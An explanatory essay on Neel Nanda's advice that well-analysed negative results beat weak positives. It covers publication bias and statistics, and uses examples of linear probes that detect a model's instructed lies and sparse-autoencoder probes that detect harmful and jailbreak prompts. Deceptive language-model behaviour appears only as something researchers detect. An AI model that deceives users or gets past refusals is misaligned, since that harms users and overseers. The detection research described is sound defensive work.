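# Negative and inconclusive results in interpretability applications: Neel Nanda's advice

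## What Nanda tells applicants about negative results

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, using its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output). Researchers hope to learn, among other things, whether a language model is deceiving its users. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He also supervises junior researchers through MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs them with mentors in AI alignment, security and governance. He has worked with about 60 of them, according to *Neel Nanda*, the MATS page about his stream (a research agenda with its mentors and the fellows who join them).

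Applicants to Nanda's stream in 2025 had to do a small piece of research and send it to him. Research often fails, as Nanda warns newcomers, so an applicant may finish the allotted hours with a hypothesis that looks false or data that could mean several things. Nanda tells newcomers that a careful negative or inconclusive result is much better than a poorly supported positive one.

### The application task

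Nanda's stream has long chosen its scholars differently from the rest of the programme. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS gave his scholars a month of remote training that ended in a research sprint, which helped decide who went on to the main phase. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the process, includes a comment from Nanda describing his admissions for a later round as "heavily based on a work task", with no interviews.

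In the round that closed on 12 September 2025 (Nanda had first announced a deadline of 29 August), the task was to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a mechanistic interpretability problem of the applicant's choice. Applicants then sent Nanda a write-up and an executive summary of what progress they had made and what they had learned. They could take up to two further hours for the summary, and general study beforehand did not count against the limit. Nanda also accepted existing work, but held it to a higher standard. He strongly recommended using language models, for coding and writing alike, though he warned that he would reject documents that read like machine-made filler. (For its Summer 2026 cohort, MATS barred applicants from writing any part of an application with a language model unless a particular test or form allowed it.)

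Nanda planned to admit about 32 applicants to a paid five-week online phase, with three part-time weeks of preparation followed by two full-time weeks of research in pairs. About eight of them, chosen largely on their work in those two weeks, would go on to a 12-week research phase in Berkeley, where each pair would write a paper and meet him for an hour and a half a week. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the next round, with the same two stages and numbers and a deadline of 23 December. It is unclear whether the stream kept its own application task after that. For the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS centrally assessed the research taste and technical skill of applicants to its empirical track. Those who advanced then ranked the streams they wanted, and MATS left further interviews and work tests to the mentors.

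When he announced the August round, Nanda wrote that his ideal application "teaches me something new". He said this means finding a hypothesis about interpretability, gathering evidence for and against it, and presenting the evidence and analysis clearly. The qualities he listed were clear writing, good taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, skepticism and pragmatism.

An applicant can meet every one of these criteria with a hypothesis that turns out to be false, and Nanda even asks for evidence against the hypothesis. But he did not rank negative results against positive ones in the announcement, and one criterion, taste, could count against a negative result. By taste he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. If nobody had reason to believe a hypothesis, Nanda learns very little when an applicant shows that it is false, however carefully they show it.

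### What the advice says, and where

Nanda makes the explicit comparison in his guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher, which he updated on 2 September 2025. Applications to his stream closed ten days later, so applicants could have read the guide while working on the task. For the December round, he put an invitation to apply at the top of the guide.

Nanda says a common mistake is to "grasp at straws to find a 'positive' result" in the belief that nothing else is worth sharing. He writes that well-analyzed negative or inconclusive results "are much better than a poorly supported positive result". He adds that he will often think well of people who release nuanced negative results, and poorly of people who pretend to have found more than they did.

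Nanda presents the comparison as his opinion and qualifies it with "often", so it is not a guarantee. He is addressing newcomers to the field in general rather than explaining how he grades the application task, although he also looks for truth-seeking and skepticism in that task.

The passage comes from the guide's section on moving from practice projects to full ones, under the heading of skepticism and truth-seeking. Nanda divides research into finding an idea, exploring, testing a hypothesis, and writing up. He calls skepticism crucial for testing and writing up, but only somewhat important while exploring, so the advice applies mainly once a researcher has a definite claim to check or report. During exploration, he wants people to move fast and drop whatever teaches them nothing, and he does not ask for a careful analysis of every dead end. The application task fits these stages into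 about 12 hours, and applicants have to notice when they have moved from exploring to making claims.

### The kinds of result, in one invented project

People use "negative result" for several things that deserve different treatment. The following example, with an invented applicant and invented results, helps to separate them.

She wants to know whether a linear probe can detect when a language model is deceiving a user. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a concept from a model's activations. It takes the activations at some point in the network as a list of numbers x, computes a weighted sum w·x + b, and outputs "deceptive" if the sum is above zero. Training sets w and b so that the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

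To train the probe, she asks an open model several hundred factual questions, telling it to answer half truthfully and lie on the other half. On new, similar questions, the probe distinguishes lies from truths 97% of the time. This is encouraging but doesn't answer her original question, because a model that deceives its users in earnest will rarely have an explicit instruction to lie in its prompt. She therefore builds a second test, in which the model plays a used-car salesman who either admits a defect in the car or hides it. Half of the dialogues are honest, so guessing would score 50%. She hypothesizes that the probe trained on instructed lies will also detect the salesman's lies.

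Suppose she runs 400 of these dialogues and the probe gets 208 right, or 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 57%. She then trains another probe directly on a separate batch of sales dialogues, and it scores 90% on the same 400. So the activations do differ between honest and deceptive salesmen, and her code can find the difference. She then goes back to the factual questions and looks at cases where the model was ordered to lie but told the truth. The original probe still classifies them as deceptive, so it seems to have learned to recognise the order. She has a negative result, meaning evidence that a hypothesis is false or that a method does not do what its users hoped, and she has a fair idea of the reason.

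Taken alone, the 52% is a null result, meaning that the test detected no effect. A null result is evidence that there is no effect only if the test could have detected one. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real effect. Suppose the probe's true accuracy on sales dialogues were 60%. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test on 400 dialogues would have about a 98% chance of showing that the probe beats guessing, compared with about 13% for a test on 20 dialogues.

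Now suppose she ran short of time and tested only 20 dialogues, and the probe got 11 right. This is also a null result, but the confidence interval runs from 34% to 74%, so the probe might be worthless or rather good. Her result is inconclusive, meaning that the evidence does not separate the competing hypotheses.

More data would fix that problem, but it does not fix every inconclusive result. Say the probe scores 85% on all 400 dialogues, and then she finds that a crude keyword search also scores 85%, because the honest salesmen nearly always use the word "rust" and the dishonest ones hardly ever do. The keyword search is her baseline, the simpler or standard method that a new method must beat to be worth using. The probe may be detecting deception or just talk of rust. Another thousand dialogues written in the same way wouldn't show which, so she needs different ones.

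An overclaimed result is a conclusion, positive or negative, stated more strongly than its evidence supports. She would be overclaiming if she stopped at the 97% and announced that linear probes detect deception. She would also be overclaiming if she concluded from the 52% that linear probes cannot detect deception, because her own sales-trained probe does quite well at it and she has studied only one model. Sweeping negative conclusions sound modest, so it is easy to overlook that they are overclaimed.

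Suppose an applicant grasps at straws, as Nanda warns against, after her probe gets a disappointing 11 of 20 dialogues right. She has probed only one of her model's 32 layers, so she trains a probe on each of the others, finds one that gets 15 right, and reports an accuracy of 75%. Coin tosses would do that well about 2% of the time in a single attempt, but the chance of at least one such result in 32 independent attempts is about 49%. Neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so the true chance for her search is somewhere between 2% and 49%. A reader who sees only the best layer can't know that she tried the others, or take this into account.

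A bug in the applicant's code can also produce what looks like a null result. If she took the activations from the blank padding after each answer instead of from the answer itself, the probe would score about 50% whatever the truth about deception. Such bugs can be hard to notice. Nanda warns newcomers that open models expect different text formats, and that the wrong format may hurt a model's performance only slightly while corrupting the results. An applicant who knows her pipeline broke has nothing to report about deception, and one who only suspects it can call her result inconclusive at most.

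### What the advice ranks, and what it leaves open

Sorting results by their direction and by the strength of their support gives four combinations, which the same project can illustrate.

| | Well supported | Poorly supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | The probe clearly beats the keyword search on 400 dialogues where vocabulary gives nothing away | The best of 32 layers gets 15 of 20 dialogues right |
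| **Negative** | The probe scores 52% on 400 dialogues, while a probe trained on sales dialogues scores 90% | The probe gets 11 of 20 right, and the applicant concludes that it does not work |

Nanda ranks a well-supported negative result far above a poorly supported positive one. He does not say that a well-supported negative is worth as much as a well-supported positive, and an applicant who shows that a probe catches dishonest salesmen has probably given him more to use than one who shows that it doesn't. He doesn't praise poorly supported negatives either, so an applicant who reports "It didn't work" after one attempt on 20 dialogues gets no credit for candour.

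Nanda ranks inconclusive results alongside negative ones, though they have no row in the table. Supporting an inconclusive result presumably means showing that the evidence cannot decide the question, and why. The applicant who finds the trouble with "rust" can show that her dialogues are unfit to test the probe and describe better ones, which would help anyone about to use similar dialogues.

Nanda does not advise writing up every failed attempt. He tells beginners to start with throwaway projects of one to five days and not to worry about writing them up. Later, when they work in sprints of a week or two, he wants them to move on after each one unless the project looks truly promising. He thinks a project merits a public paper if its author learned something cool from it. Applicants to his stream could also drop one idea for another inside the 20 hours, but unlike people working on their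 own, they had to send him something at the end. Many must have had to decide how to describe a result they had not wanted.

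## Why a careful negative result can be worth more than a weak positive one

Nanda ranks the two kinds of result in a couple of sentences and doesn't argue for the ranking at length. His other advice on skepticism supplies most of an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Most new hypotheses are false.
2. Researchers want their hypotheses to be true, and this affects what they find and report.
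3. A weakly supported positive result is therefore often wrong, and it misleads whoever believes it.
4. A careful negative result gives readers good reason to doubt a hypothesis they might otherwise have relied on.
5. Someone who handles a negative result well shows a mentor the judgement he is selecting for.

The first four claims are about what a result is worth to its readers, and the last is about what a mentor can infer about its author. An applicant might show excellent judgement in ruling out a hypothesis that only she ever believed, even if the result is worth little to readers.

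### Most new hypotheses are false

Nanda tells newcomers to treat every research result as false until they have shown otherwise. He estimates that at least 50% of papers are basically useless because their authors were not skeptical enough. He often sees a simple, boring explanation for a paper's observations that the authors never tested. He also says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false.

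Nanda's 50% figure is his opinion as someone who reads a lot of papers, not a count from a sample. It also isn't quite an estimate of how many hypotheses are false, since a badly tested hypothesis may still be true.

There is no good figure for how often findings in mechanistic interpretability replicate, but there is one for genetics, and it is low. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of these links at least three times, and only six replicated consistently. Some of the other 160 may be real effects that small studies missed. Geneticists also had a vast number of variants to choose from, while interpretability researchers, one hopes, usually have better reasons for their guesses.

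Nanda adds that exciting results are even more likely to be false than dull ones, because most true results are not exciting and a fair number of false ones are. This makes sense if people find a result exciting because they didn't expect it. An unexpected hypothesis starts out improbable, so it needs more evidence to become as credible as a likely one.

Positive results in machine learning can depend on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that compared machine learning with standard numerical methods for solving the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning did better, but 60 of them used a weak baseline. For example, some timed a fast, rough machine-learning solver against a standard solver set to much higher accuracy than it needed.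 The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. They mostly chose highly cited articles for this, so the same proportion may not hold for the rest.

### Researchers tend to find what they hope for

In *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation address at Caltech, Richard Feynman (1974) described how physicists measured the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan's value was slightly too low because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The values that later physicists published rose gradually to the correct one, each a little higher than the last. Feynman's explanation was that physicists looked for a mistake when their number was far above Millikan's, but didn't look so hard when it was close.

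Errors that produce positive results can survive without anyone lying. An applicant whose probe scores 52% will check her code for bugs, but if it scores 97% she may not. Either number could be wrong, and she is much more likely to catch an error that lowered the score than one that raised it.

Feynman wanted scientists to report everything that might invalidate their experiments, and to decide to publish a test "whichever way it comes out". If they publish only one kind of result, they can make almost any argument look good. Five years later, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem. In the extreme case he imagined, journals contain the 5% of studies that came out positive by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers. He also proposed a way to calculate how many unseen null studies would overturn a set of published ones.

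Rosenthal's drawers are an example of publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be written up and published more often than negative ones of equal quality. This bias is hard to measure because most unpublished studies are out of sight. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) studied it by comparing ordinary papers with registered reports, which a journal reviews and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. They took all 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018, and a random sample of 152 papers from 633 journals that mentioned testing a hypothesis. The result for the first hypothesis in each paper was positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

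The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Tests with 80% power miss a fifth of real effects, so psychologists who reported everything would get at most 80% positives, even if every hypothesis they tested were true. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because psychologists chose which format to use and may have saved their riskier hypotheses for registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that some of the gap is plausibly due to less publication bias in registered reports, fewer false positives, or both.

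Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that authors often bundle several changes to a model and report that the bundle works, but leave out the ablations, experiments that remove one change at a time to see which ones matter. In one case they cite, a series of published improvements credited to new network designs came from better tuning, and an old design did just as well once someone tuned it properly. A paper that reports one simple idea that works and two negative results shows which idea matters, and Lipton and Steinhardt want reviewers to prefer it to a paper that combines three ideas, without ablations, for the same improvement.

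In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that negative results should be published because otherwise different groups waste time and computing power on ideas that others have already tried. This resembles Nanda's reasoning, but he doesn't trace his advice on negative results to it. He does recommend an essay by Steinhardt, but on how to prioritise research.

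### How much each result should change a reader's mind

With some assumptions about the tests, we can put numbers on the argument. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a formula for the chance that a positive result is true. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those researchers test, P the power of their tests, and α the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a test reports an effect when there is none. The chance that a positive result is true is then PR / (PR + α).

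Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, with 80% power. On average, they will detect 8 of the 10. If the false-positive rate is 5%, they will also get 4.5 false positives from the 90 false hypotheses, so 8 of their 12.5 positives will be true. If the rate is 20%, they will get 18 false positives, and only 8 of 26 positives will be true.

| Power | False-positive rate | Chance the hypothesis is true after a positive | Chance it is true after a null |
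|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 8% |

Researchers can easily end up with a false-positive rate of 20%, though few would knowingly accept one. Someone who tries five independent variants of an experiment, each with a 5% rate, has a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵). If she reports only the variant that worked, her readers will assume the 5% rate in the first row of the table, when the actual rate is roughly the 20% in the second.

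Ioannidis also accounts for bias by assuming that researchers turn some share of what should have been negative results into positive ones. If they do this to one in ten, the 64% in the first row falls to 39%. He thought the problem would be worse in fields where methods were still unsettled and people reported only their best results, and gave artificial intelligence as an example.

The numbers also support Nanda's suspicion of exciting results. If only 1 in 100 hypotheses of some surprising kind is true, a positive result from the careful test in the first row has a 14% chance of being right.

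A null result from that careful test lowers the chance that a hypothesis is true from 10% to about 2%, because only 2 of the 87.5 nulls come from true hypotheses. With 30% power the chance falls only to about 8%, so the researcher learns little, which is why Nanda's qualifier "well-analyzed" matters.

The careful null is slightly stronger evidence than the weak positive. The null is nearly five times as likely to turn up if the hypothesis is false as if it is true, while the weak positive, at a 20% false-positive rate, is four times as likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The weak positive still moves the probability further, from 10% to 31%, and gives a decent lead to a reader who knows exactly how weak it is. If someone then repeats the experiment carefully and gets another positive, the probability rises to 88%, which is in line with the argument of Moonesinghe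 and colleagues that even a little replication makes a finding much more likely to be true.

Readers usually don't know how many versions an author tried. A reader who assumes one test at a 5% false positive rate will treat the weak positive as sixteen-to-one evidence when it is only four-to-one. Much of the case against weak positives therefore depends on how authors present them, and an author who writes "I tried five versions and one worked" has removed most of the harm.

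The calculation is uncontroversial, but its inputs are disputed. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed with Ioannidis that more claims are false than many people suspect. But they objected that his proof that *most* findings are false was partly circular, because his model allowed no study to provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85% credible. The figure of 10 true hypotheses in 100 for interpretability is invented, and a researcher who picks her hypotheses well would do better. If half of her hypotheses were true, even the weak positive would be right 80% of the time.

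### What a mentor can learn from it

Nanda has another reason to care about this because he is also selecting applicants. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he says that he tries to assess an applicant's potential and that the process is very noisy. Some of the noise comes from whether the applicant's hypothesis turned out to be true, which the applicant only partly controls.

Suppose 100 careful applicants each test one hypothesis at a 5% false-positive rate, and 100 careless ones do so at 20%, with everything else as in the example above. The careful group would produce 12 or 13 positive results and the careless group 26. A mentor who admitted everybody with a positive result would take two careless applicants for each careful one. Feynman ended his address with a similar real case. The departing director of an institute of parapsychology had recommended training only students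 who could get psychic results to an acceptable extent, and not wasting time on those who got only chance results. If there are no psychic powers, this policy selects students who are lucky or sloppy.

A disappointing result also lets a mentor see judgment that a pleasing one may hide, because the applicant has to decide whether to believe it, what else could explain it, and how much to claim. Nanda says that people who hire interpretability researchers want to know whether a candidate can critically evaluate research, especially their own. It's hard to fake that ability while explaining why one's own idea failed. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that in its field, a convincing negative result often takes stronger controls and more careful reasoning than a small positive improvement.

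### There are endless ways to be wrong

The biologist Steven Wiley (2008), in *No to negative data*, thinks that negative results are mostly not worth publishing. He argues that there are only a few correct hypotheses and essentially infinitely many incorrect ones, so ruling out one more barely helps. He can remember a positive result by attaching it to a concept, but doesn't know what to do with a negative one, and he already has too much to read. He exempts trials showing that a drug doesn't work, since society has an interest in knowing that.

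Wiley is right about hypotheses that nobody had reason to believe. In the example above, the careful null result lowered the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 2%, and few people would have acted on it at 10% anyway. But if informed people gave a hypothesis a 50% chance, the same result would lower that to 17%, and some of them should change their plans. Wiley's exemption for drug trials fits this, because people test a drug on patients only once they have serious hopes for it, and doctors will prescribe it if nobody tells them that it failed.

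The list of alternatives is also sometimes finite. In Harvard Magazine's *The Power of Negative Thinking* (2003), Bjorn Olsen, who helped start a journal for negative results, gave the example of geneticists looking for a disease gene within a known stretch of chromosome. Each gene they rule out shortens the list for everyone else. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position when many of them try the same few methods on the same few open models.

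How useful a negative result is depends largely on whether its author explains the failure. Karl and colleagues point to work from 1994 on why recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, were so hard to train. The training signal shrank as it passed back through the steps. Three years later, other researchers designed a network specifically to fix this, and it became a standard tool. Reporting only that recurrent networks don't learn well would have helped them much less.

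*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an AI agent attempted three numerical simulation tasks. The agent failed all three without any records of earlier work, solved one with records of what had succeeded on related problems, and solved all three with records of what had failed. Successful set-ups did not always carry over to the new problem, and the agent could see from the failure records where they would break. Three tasks are far too few to settle anything, but the result is some evidence that negative results can be useful.

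### A novice's null may be a bug

Wiley also held that negative results often come from experimental error, according to a summary in the European Association of Science Editors' *No to Negative Data* (2009). This seems to me the most serious objection to taking an applicant's null result at face value, because newcomers make many mistakes.

Suppose one in three applicants has a broken pipeline that can find an effect only by chance. The average power of tests across all applicants then falls from 80% to 55%, and a null result lowers the probability that a hypothesis is true from 10% to 5%, rather than to the 2% it would reach with a working pipeline. A reader who can't tell which pipelines are broken has to discount every null result.

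In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of software for detecting deepfakes, a new design at first appeared to do worse than its rival. The deficit disappeared when the researchers changed how they trained it. After matching the training for both designs, they still found no detectable benefit from the new design's special components. The first negative result came from the training, so only the second was evidence about the design.

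Karl and colleagues reply that errors can produce positive results as well. Bugs may be more common behind negative results, but lucky settings and hand-picked datasets are more common behind positive ones, and both problems call for a better experiment. This is fair, but it doesn't make an applicant's negative result more believable. She still needs a check like the invented applicant's second probe, which might take one of her twelve hours.

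### Finding something is also a skill

A mentor might still prefer the applicant who found something. Good researchers choose problems that work out more often than chance would suggest. This takes taste, which Nanda lists among the things he looks for. Karl and colleagues concede that the average paper with an improvement probably has more impact than the average paper without one. Lipton and Steinhardt report that readers of their drafts suspected a faster, messier field might make more progress. One breakthrough paper in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some of the techniques later proved unnecessary. But the result was so large, and the experiments so expensive, that it was perhaps not worth waiting for the ablations.

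None of this helps a weak positive result much. The image-recognition result was a huge improvement on a public benchmark, so readers could be confident that the system worked even if they didn't know which parts mattered. An applicant whose best layer classified 15 of 20 dialogues correctly has no comparable evidence, and Nanda can't yet tell whether she found anything.

Taste is harder to judge from a negative result. If an applicant's ideas failed repeatedly, a mentor would have reason to doubt her choice of problems, but one failure in 12 hours could happen to anyone. The mentor can still look at why she expected the idea to work and how soon she noticed that it didn't.

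## What a well-analysed negative result looks like in interpretability

Nanda doesn't define "well-analyzed", but his guide lists good scientific habits, and an applicant can turn most of them into checks on a negative result. He seems to have written the list with positive claims in mind, so some habits need adapting.

### Checks for a negative result

Nanda tells researchers to compare a technique with the alternatives people would actually use, and to tune those alternatives as carefully as their own technique, which guards against false successes. Researchers reporting a negative result risk a false failure instead, because almost any technique will fail if they try it only once on default settings. They need to tune the failed technique at least as much as the baseline that beat it.

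He also recommends ablations, and gives the example of a method for making a model forget things. Its inventors believed it pushed the model's activations in a meaningful direction, but later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because any large enough push broke the model. Changing one part at a time can also show where a failure comes from, as the invented applicant's second probe did.

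To prevent cherry-picking, Nanda wants write-ups to include some randomly chosen examples. Readers of a negative result can use them to judge whether the test was any good. For example, if a model was supposed to lie while playing a salesman, ten random dialogues might be enough to show that it mostly didn't.

Nanda also suggests informal preregistration, which means tracking which results a researcher saw before she settled on her claim. If she hopes for a positive result, she should write down beforehand what score would count against her hypothesis. Otherwise she can switch to a slightly different hypothesis each time one fails and never get a negative result.

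Nanda says novices often neglect dull explanations. For a null result, these include a bug, bad labels, or a probe in the wrong layer. A positive control rules out many of them. The researcher runs the same procedure on a case where she knows the effect exists. If the procedure misses it there, its failure to find an effect elsewhere is weak evidence that none exists. Positive controls aren't on Nanda's list, but a null result is hard to believe without one. A null result also needs an uncertainty estimate, to show how large an effect the test could have missed, and a conclusion limited to what the researcher tested.

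An applicant can't do all of this for every experiment in 12 hours. A positive control and a fair comparison probably matter most, because without them nobody can tell whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was flawed.

### Sparse autoencoders and harmful requests

Nanda co-wrote two long negative reports in early 2025, so they are a reasonable guide to what he means by good analysis. Both are about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then the most fashionable tool in the field. An SAE is a network trained to turn a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstruct the activations from the latents as closely as it can. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept they can interpret.

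Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check an SAE's latents against the right answers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked with Nanda at DeepMind, reasoned in March 2025 that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already be useful for something. They chose the task of detecting user prompts that ask for something harmful. Some of these prompts included a jailbreak, extra text meant to get round a model's refusals.

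The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on prompts unlike those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. They thought a probe limited to a few SAE latents would be more likely to find the concepts that mattered.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous instruction. The score was the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

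The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used only the best single latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The linear probe served as both a baseline and a positive control. Its near-perfect score shows that the information was in the activations, so the SAE probes didn't fail because it was missing. The SAE probes also succeeded on familiar prompts, which makes a simple bug unlikely.

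Smith and colleagues had trained their original SAEs on general text rather than chatbot conversations, so they also tried training them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap. Then they ran what amounts to an ablation, training linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. With the original SAEs, the AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAEs were losing information that the probes needed.

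SAEs did help the team clean the data. One latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed differences like this before the final comparison. They pointed out that this was slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns.

The negative result was inconclusive about why the SAEs lost, and the researchers couldn't say for certain. Perhaps harmful intent isn't made up of a few simple concepts, or perhaps the SAEs had failed to learn the right ones. In hindsight, the researchers were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have won.

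The team nevertheless gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They wrote that the probing result alone would not have justified this, but that other groups had found SAEs disappointing for other uses, and that the successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but didn't call SAEs useless or tell others to stop working on them.

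### The same question on 113 datasets

A poor result on a single task might only mean that the task suits SAEs badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with other methods on 113 datasets. The tasks included telling whether a headline had made the front page and whether one statement followed from another. Kantamneni and Engels led the work as scholars in Nanda's MATS stream, and Nanda was the senior author.

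They used five baseline methods, from logistic regression (a kind of linear probe) to small neural networks, and tried ten settings for each. For the SAE probes, they first compared many SAEs and kept the kind that did best. To build each probe, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those.

Kantamneni and colleagues didn't expect SAEs to outperform ordinary probes when good data was plentiful, so they looked for an advantage in four harder regimes, where an ordinary probe might learn the wrong thing.

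| Regime | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted prompts | Eight datasets with altered test prompts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

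With this many methods and datasets, some SAE probes will score best by luck, as the best of the invented applicant's 32 layers did. For the first two regimes, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. They picked whichever baseline did best on validation data, recorded its score on separate test data, then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. The difference between the two test scores is what SAEs add. With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly.

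This procedure needs validation data that resembles the test data. They didn't have such data for noisy labels or shifted prompts, so in those settings they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

They also traced one of the failures to its cause. A latent that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. They tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. This is much more informative than the low score alone because it shows that the latent detected something narrower than the concept.

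In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they often nearly reached the opposite conclusion. They were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", but each time the advantage shrank or vanished when they found a stronger baseline. For example, their first SAE probes used only the last token (a word or piece of a word) in each prompt, and beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole prompt, but the baselines were still using only the last token. Once the baselines also had a good way to use the whole prompt, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

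Kantamneni and Engels say they really wanted SAEs to win, which makes their negative result easier to believe. Like the physicists Feynman described, they had a reason to look hard for mistakes in a result they disliked, but the result stayed negative.

They kept a few results in favour of SAEs. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent often didn't match the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Ordinary logistic regression could find such errors too, but the latent did better on the mislabelled sentences. They also found SAEs much more convenient for this sort of work.

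The study's main gap is that it lacks a case in which SAE probes should win. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage, and suggest testing this on small models trained on board games, where researchers know the concepts. That test would provide the missing positive control. They call their work a "single rigorously evaluated datapoint" about SAEs, which seems right, but they also write of "fundamental limitations in current SAE methodologies", which is a bigger claim.

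### Whether SAEs failed, or interpretability did

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong conclusion from its probing experiments. He argued that they tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which isn't fundamentally a claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people could understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might do no better on unfamiliar data than a probe that used all the activations. Marks thought the results showed limits of interpretability more generally, on a task where there had been no strong reason to expect it to help.

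Marks doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never examine what it has learned. So when a linear probe beats an SAE, he becomes less optimistic about interpretability as a whole. He would accept a test in which people read the descriptions of the latents and choose which ones the probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three of their shifted datasets, but a language model chose the latents. On two of them, dropping less relevant latents raised the score by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost on the unfamiliar prompts.

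A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post raised a related problem with their decision to probe the same layer for every task, which they chose because the baselines did best there on average. If a model represents a concept clearly only in another layer, a baseline can still combine many weak clues from the probed layer, while a probe limited to a few latents can't. Someone replied that this does favour the baselines somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

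Nanda told Marks that the probing work was only one of the reasons he had changed his mind. He had also seen other applications fail and people discover flaws in SAEs, and he thought good uses would be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. He would have been happy if SAEs had come close to the linear probes without beating them. He said his own team disagreed about how much the probing result mattered.

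Marks is right that losing to a linear probe doesn't show that SAEs in particular are at fault, but the loss in the reconstruction experiment does come from the SAEs. The probes there could use everything in the reconstruction, not just a few latents, and they still did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that these SAEs discard useful information and that probes built on a few of their latents rarely beat well-tuned alternatives. These results are only weak evidence about whether SAEs help researchers explore a model or dataset when they don't yet know what they are looking for.

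Nanda's stream kept using SAEs for exploration. MATS (2025) lists a project by two of his summer scholars, Lily Sun and Nick Jiang, who found SAEs promising for analysing large collections of text, for example to find how two datasets differ. By September 2025, Nanda told newcomers that incremental SAE research was a fad near its end, though he still recommended SAEs for investigating mysterious behaviour. Around the end of that year, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on tasks where they can measure whether interpretability helps.

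### What applicants and scholars have published

It's hard to know how applicants have responded to Nanda's advice. Most applications are private, and he seems not to have published an acceptance rate for applications with negative results. Applicants who post their work are also unusual, since they had something they were willing to show.

One of the clearest examples is a 2025 post by Adam Newgas, *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, which describes three projects that hadn't led to much. One was about how language models multiply. It was probably his application task for Nanda's stream, because a reply mentions such a submission and the code is in a folder labelled "takehome". The projects predate the September 2025 version of Nanda's guide, so they aren't a response to it.

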